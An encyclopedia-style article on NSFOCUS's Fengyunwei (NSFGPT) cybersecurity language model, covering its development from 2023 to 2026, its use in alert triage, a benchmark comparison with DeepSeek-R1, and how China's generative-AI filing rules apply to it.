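# Fengyunwei (NSFGPT), NSFOCUS's large language model for cybersecurity

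## What Fengyunwei is and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

Fengyunwei (风云卫), called NSFGPT in English, is a large language model for cybersecurity that the Chinese company NSFOCUS launched in 2023. A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word across a very large body of writing. Fengyunwei had extra training on security material. Since 2024, the Chinese name has also covered a platform that surrounds the model with smaller models, security tools and agents (programs in which a language model plans steps and calls tools to complete a task). In documents from 2026, "Fengyunwei" therefore usually refers to much more than the 2023 model.

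NSFOCUS (绿盟科技) was founded in April 2000, is headquartered in Beijing and is listed in Shenzhen. Its annual report for 2023, *2023年年度报告* (2024), lists government bodies, financial firms, telecoms operators, and energy and transport companies among its customers. It sells them intrusion-prevention systems, web application firewalls, vulnerability scanners and equipment that absorbs denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic until it fails. Much of this is NSFOCUS software on servers bought from other companies. NSFOCUS also sells security testing, consulting, emergency response and continuous monitoring. Its revenue was RMB 2,541 million in 2025, according to *Operations Poised for Inflection in 2026* (2026), a note from the broker Huatai Securities (华泰证券).

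### Why a security company would train its own model

General-purpose language models learn mostly from public text, but much of what a security analyst handles, such as device logs, captured attack code and notes on past incidents, never becomes public. A vendor that has collected such material for twenty years can train a model on it. NSFOCUS stresses this advantage. *Enhancing Network Security with SecLLM*, the download page for its white paper, credits the model's accuracy to "valuable non-public security data". That is plausible, but only a comparison with a good general-purpose model could show how much the private data helps.

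Another motive is workload, because security staff receive more alerts than they can read properly. An alert is a message from a security device that some activity may be an attack. Wu Tianhao, who runs NSFOCUS's product group, said in August 2025 that staff face tens of thousands to several hundred thousand raw alerts a day. His remarks appear in *绿盟科技重磅发布AI安全运营新成果,全面驱动智能攻防体系升级*, an account of a company launch event that the news site Huanqiu (环球网) reposted with an advertising label. Confidentiality matters too, since a bank or a ministry may refuse to send its logs to an outside model, while a vendor with its own model can install it inside the customer's network.

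Fengyunwei followed several earlier AI projects at NSFOCUS's Tianshu laboratory (天枢实验室). According to the company's own chronology in its half-year report, *2025 年半年度报告* (绿盟科技, 2025), the laboratory turned AI detection algorithms into a product in 2017 and added AI to a security operations platform in 2020. In 2021 it built a knowledge graph of attacks and defences, a database that stores facts as links, such as the link between a flaw and the software it affects. An engineering system for security analysis followed in 2022 and the language model in 2023. Some of the earlier systems later became components around the model.

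### The names

Fengyunwei and NSFGPT are two names for the same model, which NSFOCUS (绿盟科技) introduces in its 2023 annual report as "风云卫大模型（NSFGPT）". The report describes it as a model for the security industry that supports decisions in security operations, detection and response, attack-and-defence work and question answering. *SecLLM*, NSFOCUS's English overview of the white paper, uses "SecLLM" for the technology and "NSFGPT" for the product built on it.

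The distinction between SecLLM and the product is less clear. The name SecLLM tends to appear in discussions of method, and Fengyunwei in descriptions of what is for sale, but NSFOCUS also offers SecLLM directly on its download page, as a cloud service or a local installation. The company's 2025 half-year report uses SecLLM as the name of the model it developed in 2023.

The Fengyunwei platform, whose full name is the "AI security capability platform" (AI安全能力平台), includes more than the large model. A summary of the 2024 annual report, which 绿盟科技 (2025) published in April 2025, describes the large model as the core of the platform. The other parts are various small AI models, a knowledge graph, a knowledge base, threat intelligence (information on known attackers and the addresses and files they use) and security tools.

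Qingfengwei (清风卫) is a different product line, although its Chinese name shares two of three characters with Fengyunwei. Fengyunwei uses AI to do security work, while Qingfengwei protects AI systems from attack and misuse. On 12 October 2026, NSFOCUS launched Qingfengwei AI-DR, which guards a customer's AI agents once they are running, and a "red team" agent that probes AI applications before they go live. NSFOCUS's reasoning was that agents choose their own steps and act on other systems, so a company has to restrain what they do as well as what they write, according to the financial site Jinrongjie (金融界) in *绿盟科技发布的两款AI智能体安全产品分别用于上线前安全评估与部署后运行防护* (2026).

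NSFOCUS presented the two lines as a pair in a stock-exchange announcement of 2 December 2026, which Sina (新浪网) covered in *绿盟科技：AI安全相关业务产生的收入占公司营业收入的比例较小* (2026). A company figure for "AI security" business is therefore not necessarily a figure for Fengyunwei.

### How NSFOCUS made the model

NSFOCUS lists a Chinese white paper on SecLLM among its 2023 research publications. It announced the English version in a press release dated 25 January 2024 (NSFOCUS, 2024). The overview names seven techniques in a single line each, so the explanations below cover what such techniques usually involve.

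Building the corpus, or body of training text, is the first step. NSFOCUS describes its corpus as "dual-flywheel" but doesn't explain what the two flywheels are. In this field, a flywheel is a loop in which the model makes judgements in daily use, people correct them, and the corrected cases become new training examples. NSFOCUS has at least one such loop, through its monitoring service, the Eagle Eye (鹰眼) security operations centre. The company reported that the centre produced more than 8,000 high-quality training items in 2024 and more than 10,000 for the first half of 2025.

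Incremental training means continuing to train a model that already handles language on the new corpus. This takes far less computation than training from scratch, and NSFOCUS speeds it up by splitting the work across many processors. A model commonly risks losing some general ability as it learns the specialized material. Task fine-tuning then specializes the model further with examples that pair an input with the desired output, such as a raw log line with its fields correctly separated, or an alert with an analyst's verdict.

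Inference is the process by which a finished model produces answers. A system that reads alerts all day does a lot of it, so small savings per answer determine whether the product is affordable to run. Common ways to speed up inference are storing the model's numbers at lower precision and processing many requests together. NSFOCUS describes its own approach only as "multi-dimensional optimization".

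Content control matters especially in cybersecurity because a model that can explain how to fix a vulnerability can often explain how to exploit it. The standard way to make a model decline some requests is to train it further on human judgements of good and bad answers. The overview does not cover how strictly NSFGPT refuses requests, or which users it refuses.

Tool use lets the model send a request to another program, such as a scanner or a threat-intelligence lookup, read the result and choose its next step. It can then use current facts about a network instead of relying on what it learned in training. Of the seven techniques, this one had the most lasting influence, because the agents of 2025 extend it. Private deployment means running the model on the customer's own machines so that the customer's data stays there.

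By 2023 these were well-known methods for adapting a language model to a specific field, so if Fengyunwei is distinctive, the reason is more likely its data than the methods.

Incremental training needs a model to start from, but NSFOCUS doesn't name one in the overview, on the download page, or in the product descriptions in its reports for 2023 and the first half of 2025. Nor does it give a parameter count in any of these places. This is the number of adjustable values in the network and the usual rough measure of a model's size. The company calls the model self-developed (自主研发), which could mean that it trained a network from scratch or adapted someone else's. The word "incremental" suggests the second.

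Slightly more is known about the training data. The annual report mentions security expertise and real attack-and-defence data, and at the 2025 event Wu Tianhao cited "千亿级安全样本", or security samples on the order of a hundred billion. He did not define a sample, which could be a log entry, a file or a fragment of text, so the number can't be compared with the training totals that other developers publish. It is also far larger than the 10,000-odd items that Eagle Eye gathered in the first half of 2025. The hundred billion samples are probably bulk material for incremental training, and the Eagle Eye items a small set of checked cases for fine-tuning.

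### From a question-answering model to a platform

Fan (2023), in *NSFocus harnesses AI to bolster network security*, reported in the English-language China Daily on 4 September 2023 that NSFOCUS had launched the model, but did not give the launch date. However, Ye Xiaohu, the company's chief technology officer, said it still planned to build a system to support decisions in security operations, detection and response, and question answering. The annual report of April 2024 described the system as a finished product. Users could ask it about security knowledge, operations and threat intelligence, and NSFOCUS said it also automated triage and response, penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and the writing of detection rules. The company said it had accumulated more than 500 online "scenarios" since launch, but again did not define the term.

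NSFOCUS next developed the model into an AI security capability platform that customers can install on their own premises. The 2023 annual report already describes this work, but the summary for 2024 places it in that year, and the half-year report for 2025 dates the launch to 2024. *24 年经营质量显著恢复* (谢 and 范, 2025), a Huatai Securities note, gives the same year, presumably from the company's filings. The simplest reading is that NSFOCUS began work in 2023 and released the platform in 2024, though it does not give the exact day.

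The platform added a connection to the customer's existing defences. NSFOCUS connected it to ISOP, its security management product, which collects logs and alerts from many devices in one place. Customers with ISOP could then use the model to help assess live alerts, whereas the 2023 product had mainly answered questions. During 2024 the company also connected the platform to other products, where it helps to manage device policies centrally, generate detection rules, and find and classify sensitive data.

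NSFOCUS also used the model itself. In 2024 it opened its Eagle Eye centre in an "AI+SOC" form. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team and software that watch for attacks. At Eagle Eye, the platform filters and sorts alerts, works out whether an attack succeeded and suggests a response. Li Yunlei, a technical manager at the centre, says the model was fully integrated there in 2023, while the filing gives 2024.

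### DeepSeek and the agents

In the first half of 2025, NSFOCUS made two changes that reduced its reliance on the large model alone. One involved the small models, which handle narrow detection tasks with little compute. According to NSFOCUS, researchers defined a range of high-confidence verdicts that software can act on automatically and people can check with little effort. The other changed how the large model judges an alert. NSFOCUS broke the judgement into logical steps and wrote them down as playbooks for agents to follow. An analyst can then see which step led to a verdict, and the company can change a step without retraining the model. NSFOCUS claims that this considerably reduced how often it has to train the model and the cost of each update.

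In the same months, NSFOCUS released a multi-agent application centre on the platform and agents for data-security work such as classifying data and spotting sensitive records. One of these, a classification assistant, could run on the Fengyunwei platform or on general models such as those from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that publishes its models for others to download and run.

At the launch event on 29 August 2025, NSFOCUS named that combination the "Fengyunwei + DeepSeek" dual base. The appeal is probably that a strong general model brings reasoning ability that a security vendor could hardly afford to train, while the specialised model brings security knowledge. The account carried by 环球网 does not specify how the two models divide the work or which DeepSeek model is in use. The pairing makes Fengyunwei harder to assess, because good results from the platform after this date may be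 partly due to DeepSeek. It also means that "self-developed" no longer describes the whole platform.

NSFOCUS also said at the event that Fengyunwei had more than 20 built-in agents. They include agents that detect phishing emails, analyse suspicious files, parse logs in unfamiliar formats and write reports. Customers can combine agents into a workflow by dragging and connecting boxes. They can also adapt them, for instance by telling the sensitive-information agent what their company regards as sensitive. Each agent can work alone or inside another NSFOCUS product.

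The most ambitious item of the day was a new penetration-testing system built on the platform. Several layered agents use a store of attack knowledge to divide a test into smaller tasks. A scheduling agent picks and runs the tools, and the system recommends an attack path based on the knowledge graph and records of how people exploit known flaws. It has a direct mode for dealing with ordinary weaknesses quickly and a deep mode for well-defended targets, and it keeps a human in the loop. Xu Weiqiang, a product director, called it the first system in China in which AI agents complete a penetration test end to end on a real network. The claim comes from the company's promotional copy, which includes no test to support it.

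On 3 December 2026, Jinrongjie's *绿盟科技两日收盘涨幅偏离值累计30.36%，公告称AI安全业务尚处起步阶段* described Fengyunwei as having evolved from a large model to the AI security capability platform and then to a "security digital human platform" (安全数字人平台). The article carries a notice that AI wrote it from third-party data. It gives no release date or list of functions for the new platform, only the general aim of a system that senses, judges, responds and keeps improving. "Digital human" here more likely means something like an agent or group of agents with a job in the security team than an on-screen avatar, which is the term's usual meaning in Chinese. With so little detail, it is hard to tell whether there is new software behind the name or mostly new packaging.

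NSFOCUS refers to these stages as the model, the platform and the dual base, and dates them by year or event. It does not give them version numbers.

### Smart Security 4.0

The only version number that appears is for the company's strategy, "smart security" (智慧安全). NSFOCUS has used the phrase since 2015, and its reports for 2023 to 2025 refer to version 3.0. Ye Xiaohu announced Smart Security 4.0 on 21 October 2026 at the company's TechWorld conference in Beijing. The fullest account is 中华网's *驭智·HARNESS 以智慧安全重构攻防新秩序｜绿盟科技2026 TechWorld智慧安全大会在京召开* (2026), which reads as if the company wrote it.

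Ye argued that AI widens the attacker's advantage and that defenders without it will fall badly behind. His answer has three parts. An "intelligence-native" base makes AI a basic component of the security architecture and requires AI systems to have security built in. "Continuous evolution" means that models and agents keep learning from encounters with attackers. "Autonomous operation" means that people and AI share a defence that runs around the clock. This last part is also the closest thing to a rationale for the "digital human" label used six weeks later.

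Wu Jiangxing, who directs a national research centre for digital switching systems, told the conference that AI-driven attacks are surpassing the abilities of human experts, and he wanted engineers to design security into digital systems from the outset (summarised in 东方财富网's *邬江兴：AI驱动的智能自主攻击正在超越人类专家能力边界*, 2026). Fengyunwei, by contrast, mostly looks for signs of attack on systems that already exist.

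Within the new concept, Fengyunwei and Qingfengwei are "twin engines". Hu Zhonghua, the chairman, described the Fengyunwei model as the basis for using AI to find, analyze, judge and handle threats. NSFOCUS listed five lines of work for the two engines together. Judging by their content, four look like jobs for Fengyunwei: identifying unknown threats, finding and fixing weaknesses and checking the fixes, running security operations, and protecting data. The fifth, securing AI agents, falls to Qingfengwei. Continuous evolution is the most demanding for the model itself, because learning from attackers implies regular retraining, which the playbooks of 2025 had made less frequent. According to 中华网's account of the day, no new Fengyunwei model accompanied the concept.

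## What the model does in security operations and how well it works

Fengyunwei mainly triages security alerts, identifying which indicate real attacks, which attacks succeeded and which need action first. It does this in ISOP, NSFOCUS's security management product, and at the company's Eagle Eye centre.

### How a batch of alerts becomes a response

A customer's devices might raise 50,000 alerts in a day. Many are repeats, because an attacker who tries one trick against 300 servers can set off 300 alerts. Others are invalid, such as those raised when a firewall rule matches an odd but harmless request. The platform first removes both kinds, and the share of alerts removed is called the noise reduction rate. Merging repeats loses little because one copy stays, but discarding an alert as invalid is riskier because an analyst may never look at it.

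ISOP then scores each remaining incident by risk and lists the most urgent first. According to the launch text on 环球网, the aim is to recommend only several hundred high-value alerts for priority attention.

The next step is to judge whether an attack is real and whether it worked. In an example NSFOCUS (2025) published in an article on ISOP dated 29 April, an attacker sends a request that orders the target machine to fetch a malicious program from an outside address. The model reads the payload, the part of the request that carries the attack, and extracts that address. It then searches the network logs for a connection from the target to the address. If it finds one, the platform treats the attack as successful. Such a connection is good evidence that the command ran, although the downloaded program may still have failed.

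The agent next looks up the address in threat intelligence to see whether it belongs to a known group, and checks whether the target has the flaw the attacker tried to use. In NSFOCUS's example, the flaw is in the Realtek Jungle SDK, a software kit for network devices such as routers. An engineer doing this by hand would switch between separate pages for logs, intelligence and vulnerabilities. The agent puts the results on one page and draws the connections as a graph.

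The platform reconstructs the attack path by starting from the confirmed alert and linking records from different machines, networks and user accounts. A login from a new computer and a large file transfer may each look innocent, but together they look suspicious if the same account made both an hour after a break-in. The platform also groups similar attacks, which NSFOCUS claims lets it pinpoint the organisation behind them. This claim deserves some caution because different attackers share tools and rent the same servers.

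In the last step, the response, the platform writes a playbook, which is a scripted series of actions such as blocking an address, isolating a machine or opening a repair ticket. It can run the playbook itself if the customer has authorised this, and it also drafts the incident report. At Eagle Eye, software handles common, urgent attacks from detection to response without a person. NSFOCUS claims to find, confirm and close such incidents within five minutes where customers have given permission in advance. For the more complex incidents, a little over 20% of the total, the AI collects evidence and writes a first summary to help the analyst decide.

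Advance permission saves time but gives the software considerable power. 新浪科技's *绿盟科技入选 IDC 24 项 AI 赋能安全技术路线图，12 项技术入围，居安全厂商首位* (2026), a promotional summary of a technology roadmap by the market researcher IDC, compares deploying AI that can act to opening a batch of privileged accounts. Anyone who steals its credentials or corrupts its logic can misuse everything it can access. Some customers will want stricter limits. 中华网 reports that at NSFOCUS's October 2026 conference, the former power-grid dispatch official Xin Yaozhong argued that industrial control systems cannot tolerate trial and error. He said AI may assist human judgement in some parts of these systems, but other parts must stay isolated.

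### Detection and other uses

NSFOCUS also uses the platform for detection, because triage only works on attacks that some device has noticed. The company reported that 76% of attacks in recent attack-and-defence exercises were new variants of known families. The model is meant to recognise malicious code by what it does, even if an attacker has disguised it so that it no longer matches a stored signature. The platform also learns the normal behaviour of accounts, network traffic and running programs from the logs, and flags departures from it. This should catch some attacks that have no signature, but unusual behaviour is often innocent, so flagging it may add to the alerts that triage has to clear.

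The other uses are more like those of a general assistant. NSFOCUS says the model can combine threat intelligence from several sources, extract information on ransomware, split unfamiliar logs into fields and answer security questions. A phishing agent examines suspicious emails. The launch text has no separate accuracy figures for any of these uses.

Log parsing and alert classification must run constantly, so their cost matters as much as their quality. The roadmap summary on 新浪科技 recommends small models for frequent, urgent tasks, a security model for specialist judgement, a general model for open-ended reasoning, and a router to choose between them. NSFOCUS's mix of small models, Fengyunwei and DeepSeek looks much like this arrangement.

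### The company's performance claims

NSFOCUS's early claims about the model were hard to test. In its 2023 annual report, the company said the model had reached the level of a "junior" attack-and-defence expert (初级攻防专家), which it attributed to a large body of security knowledge and vulnerability data. It didn't mention an exam, a set of tasks or a group of human experts for comparison. Later in the report, it describes the 500-plus online "scenarios" as security-operations scenarios that the model supports, but it doesn't list them, so they could be distinct jobs or variations on a few.

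At the August 2025 launch event, NSFOCUS gave more specific figures. It claimed average noise reduction above 95%, AI-assisted triage accuracy above 90%, and recognition accuracy above 95% across 77 subtypes of attack. It also said that over 40% of security incidents received automatic end-to-end responses, and that AI helped judge and handle about 77% of alert logs at its cloud operations centre. The text on 环球网 is labelled as advertising and gives no test method, sample size or list of customers. It also does not identify who decided which answers were right.

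Removing 95% of 50,000 alerts leaves 2,500, far more than some hundreds. Getting down to 500 would require removing 99%, or more than 99.8% for a customer with 300,000 alerts. The ranking step may close the gap by putting the best few hundred at the top, but someone would still have to decide whether to read the roughly 2,000 below them. The 95% figure also omits the most important drawback, which is the number of real attacks the filter discards.

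The 90% figure for triage is even harder to interpret, because accuracy depends on the mix of alerts. If one alert in a hundred is a real attack, a program that labels every alert harmless is 99% accurate but detects no attacks.

In its half-year report of the same month, NSFOCUS stated that AI independently handled 70% of alerts, from discovery to response, in the first half of 2025. According to the launch text, AI assists with 77% of alerts and 40% of incidents get an automatic response. All three figures can be true, because one incident can produce thousands of alerts and the simplest attacks tend to produce the most. Software could therefore clear 70% of alerts while closing a much smaller share of incidents. The 40% may also refer to customers' systems and the other two figures to NSFOCUS's own centre. For a buyer, the share of incidents is probably the better guide to how much work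 remains for people.

NSFOCUS reported that it had copied the Eagle Eye centre's way of working to more than 100 customers' local operations centres. Results there may be worse, since Eagle Eye has NSFOCUS's own analysts and a steady supply of corrected cases, while a customer may have messy logs and few people to check the model's verdicts. *AI重塑网络安全* (2026), a Chinese market report by 数说安全, lists among its key findings that on-premises and cloud results differ by "an order of magnitude".

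### The test against DeepSeek-R1

The best evidence about the model itself is NSFOCUS's *NSFGPT VS DeepSeek* (2025), a 13 February post that compares NSFGPT with DeepSeek-R1, a general model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company ran three rounds of tests, each with 75 alerts for real attacks and 25 harmless ones. The alerts came from detection devices on real networks, and experts labelled them. NSFOCUS separated the fields and undid any encoding or compression before giving the alerts to the model.

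R1 caught all 225 attacks but also labelled 41 of the 75 harmless alerts as attacks, a false positive rate of 54.67%. Its accuracy in telling attacks from harmless events was 86.33%, against 98.33% for NSFGPT. Both models were less accurate at deciding whether an attack was both real and successful, with R1 scoring 76.33% and NSFGPT 91.67%.

R1's results also varied from round to round. Its accuracy on the first question ranged from 82% to 90%, and because it missed no attacks, all its errors there were false positives. It wrongly flagged 18 of the 25 harmless alerts in its worst round and 10 in its best. Even 86% accuracy is only 11 points better than labelling every alert an attack, which would have scored 75% on this mix.

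R1 was also slow, averaging 32.03 seconds per alert, while NSFGPT took less than a tenth of that. One copy of R1 would need more than 18 days to process 50,000 alerts one after another, or about 22 hours for the 2,500 left after noise reduction. NSFOCUS doesn't specify the hardware, so the ratio between the models is more useful than the absolute times. Much of the delay came from R1's reasoning, which made up 67.71% of its output.

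That reasoning was of some use when NSFOCUS gave R1 a disguised web shell, a small program that an intruder uploads to control a web server. Without any special training, R1 worked out the disguised part in six of ten attempts. NSFOCUS concluded that small models and rules should filter alerts first, so that a large model has fewer to process.

In an older comparison in the same post, OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model, overrated the danger of security alerts. Human reviewers rated 408 of 577 alerts as causing no harm or slight harm, but GPT-4 rated only 15 that way, so an analyst relying on its ratings could have set aside very few alerts. GPT-4 also rated 183 alerts as severe, compared with the reviewers' 69.

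The test is more believable than the launch figures because NSFOCUS reported R1's perfect detection rate, a result that favours its rival. But NSFOCUS tuned only its own model for this work, and it doesn't say whether it kept the test alerts out of NSFGPT's training data. It would be fairer to tune both models on the same examples, or at least to give R1 some worked cases in its prompt. The test is decent evidence that tuning helps with alerts, but weak evidence that NSFOCUS's model is a better starting point for tuning.

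The post also doesn't divide NSFGPT's errors into missed attacks and false positives. If NSFGPT was tested on the same 300 alerts, its 98.33% score means it made five errors. NSFOCUS does say that R1 had higher "alarm coverage" than NSFGPT. If coverage means the share of attacks caught, NSFGPT missed at least one attack, so at most four of its errors were false positives, a false positive rate of no more than 5.3%.

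NSFOCUS claims separately that suitable tuning can bring NSFGPT's false positive rate below 1%, depending on how complex the environment is. The test can't confirm this because it included only 75 harmless alerts. A single false positive would be a rate of 1.3%, and even zero would not rule out a true rate of 3%. If there were no false positives, all five errors would be attacks that NSFGPT missed and R1 caught.

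### What the error rates mean for an analyst

Three-quarters of the alerts in the test were real attacks, whereas in daily work almost none are. In December 2021, a post on the 绿盟科技 (NSFOCUS) blog quoted a line from a paper for the 2022 USENIX security conference: "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The line reads more like a practitioner's complaint than a measurement, but it is a reasonable starting point. At that rate, if 10,000 alerts arrive, 100 are real.

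Precision, the share of alerts labelled attacks that are attacks, is the useful measure here. The table applies different false positive rates to the 9,900 harmless alerts. It assumes the model catches all 100 attacks, except in the last row, where it catches none.

| Case | False positives | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R1's rate in the test, 54.67% | 5,412 | 1.8% | 46% |
| Four false positives in 75, 5.33% | 528 | 16% | 95% |
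| NSFOCUS's claimed ceiling, 1% | 99 | 50% | 99% |
| Every alert labelled harmless | 0 | none | 99% |

At R1's false-positive rate, an analyst would open about 55 alerts for each real attack. At a 1% rate, every second alert would be real, which is a manageable workload. The unconfirmed 1% claim therefore matters more to a customer than the published 98.33%. R1's accuracy drops from 86% to 46% only because the mix of attacks and harmless activity has changed.

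Filtering alerts first greatly improves precision. If noise reduction removed 95% of the 10,000 alerts and lost no attacks, 400 harmless alerts would remain beside the 100 real ones. A 1% false positive rate would then produce four false positives and a precision of about 96%. Even R1 would reach 31%. Real results would probably be worse, because the harmless alerts left after filtering are the ones that look most like attacks.

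Precision matters even more when the software acts on its own verdicts. An analyst can dismiss a false positive in a few minutes, but a mistaken automatic block can cut off a customer or stop a business system. At 50% precision, half of all automatic blocks would stop harmless traffic. This is a good reason to automate only the verdicts with the highest confidence, as NSFOCUS does with its small models.

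### Later evidence and outside tests

The published comparison includes no general model newer than R1, which dates from January 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since then. By August 2025 NSFOCUS was pairing Fengyunwei with DeepSeek, so neither set of scores describes the platform it now sells. 中华网's account of the October 2026 conference gives no new performance figures. 数说安全 thinks companies are gaining less from training their own large models and more from the engineering around them. If that is right, a new comparison might show a smaller lead for NSFGPT, and the filters, playbooks and tools might account for more of the platform's value.

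The lack of good tests is a problem across the industry, and about a third of the companies that 数说安全 surveyed named missing evaluation as an obstacle. Some related products have had outside testing. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) covers endpoint software, which monitors individual computers, from NSFOCUS's Chinese rival Sangfor. The laboratory ran a 14-stage attack in March 2026 to see what the product detected and how it separated signal from noise. The results wouldn't be comparable with NSFGPT's, but a multi-stage attack is closer to a real intrusion than a set of separate alerts.

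*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* says in its 2026 conference slides that most studies of language models in security test isolated tasks, although each step in a real investigation depends on the one before. NSFOCUS's test also covered an isolated task. It measured verdicts on single alerts after someone had cleaned up the data, and did not cover the filter that comes before those verdicts or the attack paths and automatic responses that follow.

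## Filing under China's generative-AI rules

Under China's filing (备案) procedure, the authorities assess generative-AI services offered to the public and enter them on an official list. No official entry for Fengyunwei has been found. The rules probably don't require a filing for most of the ways NSFOCUS sells the model. A filing also wouldn't measure how well the model detects attacks, so a buyer couldn't use it in place of an independent test.

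### Which services the rules cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家互联网信息办公室), the national internet regulator, issued the rules with six other government bodies in July 2023. The rules, usually called the Interim Measures in English, took effect on 15 August. The CAC published the official text as *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023).

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in China. It exempts companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public in China. The drafters added this exemption after public comments on an April 2023 draft. In *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) interpret it as covering both research and internal company use. Under Article 22, a company that offers its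 model through a programming interface is also a provider, so leaving out a chat interface doesn't by itself exempt it.

Under Article 17, providers of services with "public-opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力) must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The Measures don't define this phrase, but it seems to refer to services that could spread opinions widely or move people to act together.

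A provider that breaks the rules faces penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Software distributors may act before the authorities do. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps. The operator said the apps lacked the licences they needed in China and cited earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters content.

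The CAC was still announcing new filings under the Measures in May 2026. Related rules have followed, including requirements to label AI-generated content, issued in March 2025, and 2026 measures on AI that imitates human interaction. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) treats the 2026 measures as the latest addition to the regulatory system.

### Three procedures that are easy to confuse

Part of the confusion arises because the filing named in Article 17 is for the algorithm. When people call a Chinese model "filed", they usually mean a separate filing for the whole service, which seems to have grown out of the security assessment in the same article. A public generative-AI product needs both filings, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Registration (登记) is a lighter procedure for a service that relies on a model someone has already filed.

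| Procedure | Who must apply | What the authorities examine | Where the result appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Providers of recommendation or deep-synthesis services with the Article 17 attributes, and firms that supply deep-synthesis technology | The applicant's self-assessment and its account of how the algorithm works | CAC lists, issued in batches |
| Generative-AI service filing (大模型备案) | Providers of public generative-AI services with those attributes | Training data, the model's output and safety measures, with technical tests | The CAC's public list, with a filing number |
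| Registration (登记) | Providers of public services with those attributes that directly call a filed model | Similar papers, but no security assessment report | CAC notices, with a launch number |

Algorithm filing is mostly paperwork. The applicant enters its own details in an online system and then those of the algorithm, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局). It must file within ten working days of the service starting. The public record includes the algorithm's basic principle, how it runs, where the applicant uses it and for what purpose. One batch in August 2024 contained 487 deep-synthesis algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024).

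Filing a whole service is more demanding. The applicant gets a form from the provincial office of the CAC, assesses its own service and submits the results with its privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords and test questions. It also supplies test accounts, some with its extra content filters and some without, presumably so that reviewers can see how safe the model is on its own. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service, then passes the application to the national office for another review. An applicant that fails there has to file again.

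Since 1 November 2025, the assessment has had a national standard, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025). Its main chapters set requirements for training data, the model and safety measures, and an appendix suggests ways to assess them. An earlier document from February 2024 covered similar topics. 贾 explains in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that it gave companies and regulators a reference for the Article 17 assessment but was not binding. The new standard is also only recommended, as the "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, indicates.

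In the introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, its English translation, Georgetown University's research centre CSET notes that the final version has more detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. This part of an assessment would matter for Fengyunwei, because security logs often contain account names, network addresses and pieces of private messages. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the final version in such a competitive industry.

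Registration has become common as more companies build on other people's models. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registrations by the end of 2025. The CAC announced another 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert lists 72 more filings and 49 more registrations for March and April. If none has lapsed, the totals are 868 filed services and 530 registrations.

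### Fengyunwei's own record

Searches for the product names 风云卫 and NSFGPT, and for the company names 绿盟科技 and 神州绿盟, turned up no official filing entry for Fengyunwei. NSFOCUS doesn't claim a filing when it describes the model in its 2023 annual report or 2025 half-year report. Both reports list the Interim Measures among the regulations that apply to the company's industry, but the list covers the whole business and doesn't show that NSFOCUS considers Fengyunwei a public service.

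A name search can miss an entry because NSFOCUS could have filed through a subsidiary or under a different product name. The annual report of NSFOCUS (绿盟科技) mentions several possible applicants. One is 北京神州天枢网络安全技术有限公司, a Beijing subsidiary set up in 2023 that shares the name Tianshu with the company's AI laboratory. It is unknown whether that subsidiary has anything to do with the model.

Only a line-by-line check of the national and Beijing lists could rule out an entry for Fengyunwei. An entry is more likely to be on the Beijing list, because NSFOCUS is headquartered in Beijing and providers apply through their local office. The city had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

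If Fengyunwei is missing from the lists, the most likely reason is that NSFOCUS sells it to organisations and regards it as exempt. A missing entry alone would not show a breach of the rules, because the duty to file depends on who can use the service.

### How the rules apply in practice

#### A question-answering service open to the public

If NSFOCUS ran a website where anyone in China could ask Fengyunwei about a software flaw, the Measures would clearly apply. NSFOCUS might also have to file, depending on how the undefined phrase in Article 17 is interpreted. Advice on patches has little to do with public opinion, but users can usually get a language model to discuss other subjects, so a cautious company would probably file.

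The closest known case, a cloud trial of Fengyunwei that NSFOCUS was running for customers in several industries at the end of 2023, is less clear. NSFOCUS was also running trials on the premises of telecoms and financial firms at the time. If only invited companies could log in to the cloud trial, NSFOCUS could reasonably argue that it wasn't serving the public. Open sign-up would weaken that argument considerably. The Measures don't define "the public", so this is a matter of interpretation. A service that reaches only users abroad clearly falls outside Article 2, which could matter for NSFGPT, the name NSFOCUS uses mainly on its international site.

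#### A copy on a customer's premises

A bank that installs Fengyunwei for its own security staff doesn't offer it to the public, so the exemption covers the bank. 段 and colleagues had this sort of internal use in mind when they wrote that the final text eased companies' worries about compliance. NSFOCUS is probably exempt too, since it supplies the model to the bank and not to the public, though Article 2 doesn't discuss suppliers separately.

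The bank would lose the exemption and become a provider if it used the same model on a help page for its account holders. If Article 17 applied to the page, someone would have to take Fengyunwei through the full filing before the bank could register, because registration requires a model that has already been filed. NSFOCUS might also have to file the algorithm as a supplier of the technology, because the deep-synthesis rules extend that duty to "technical supporters". Customers who want to build public services therefore have a reason to ask NSFOCUS about a filing, even if they don't need one for their own analysts.

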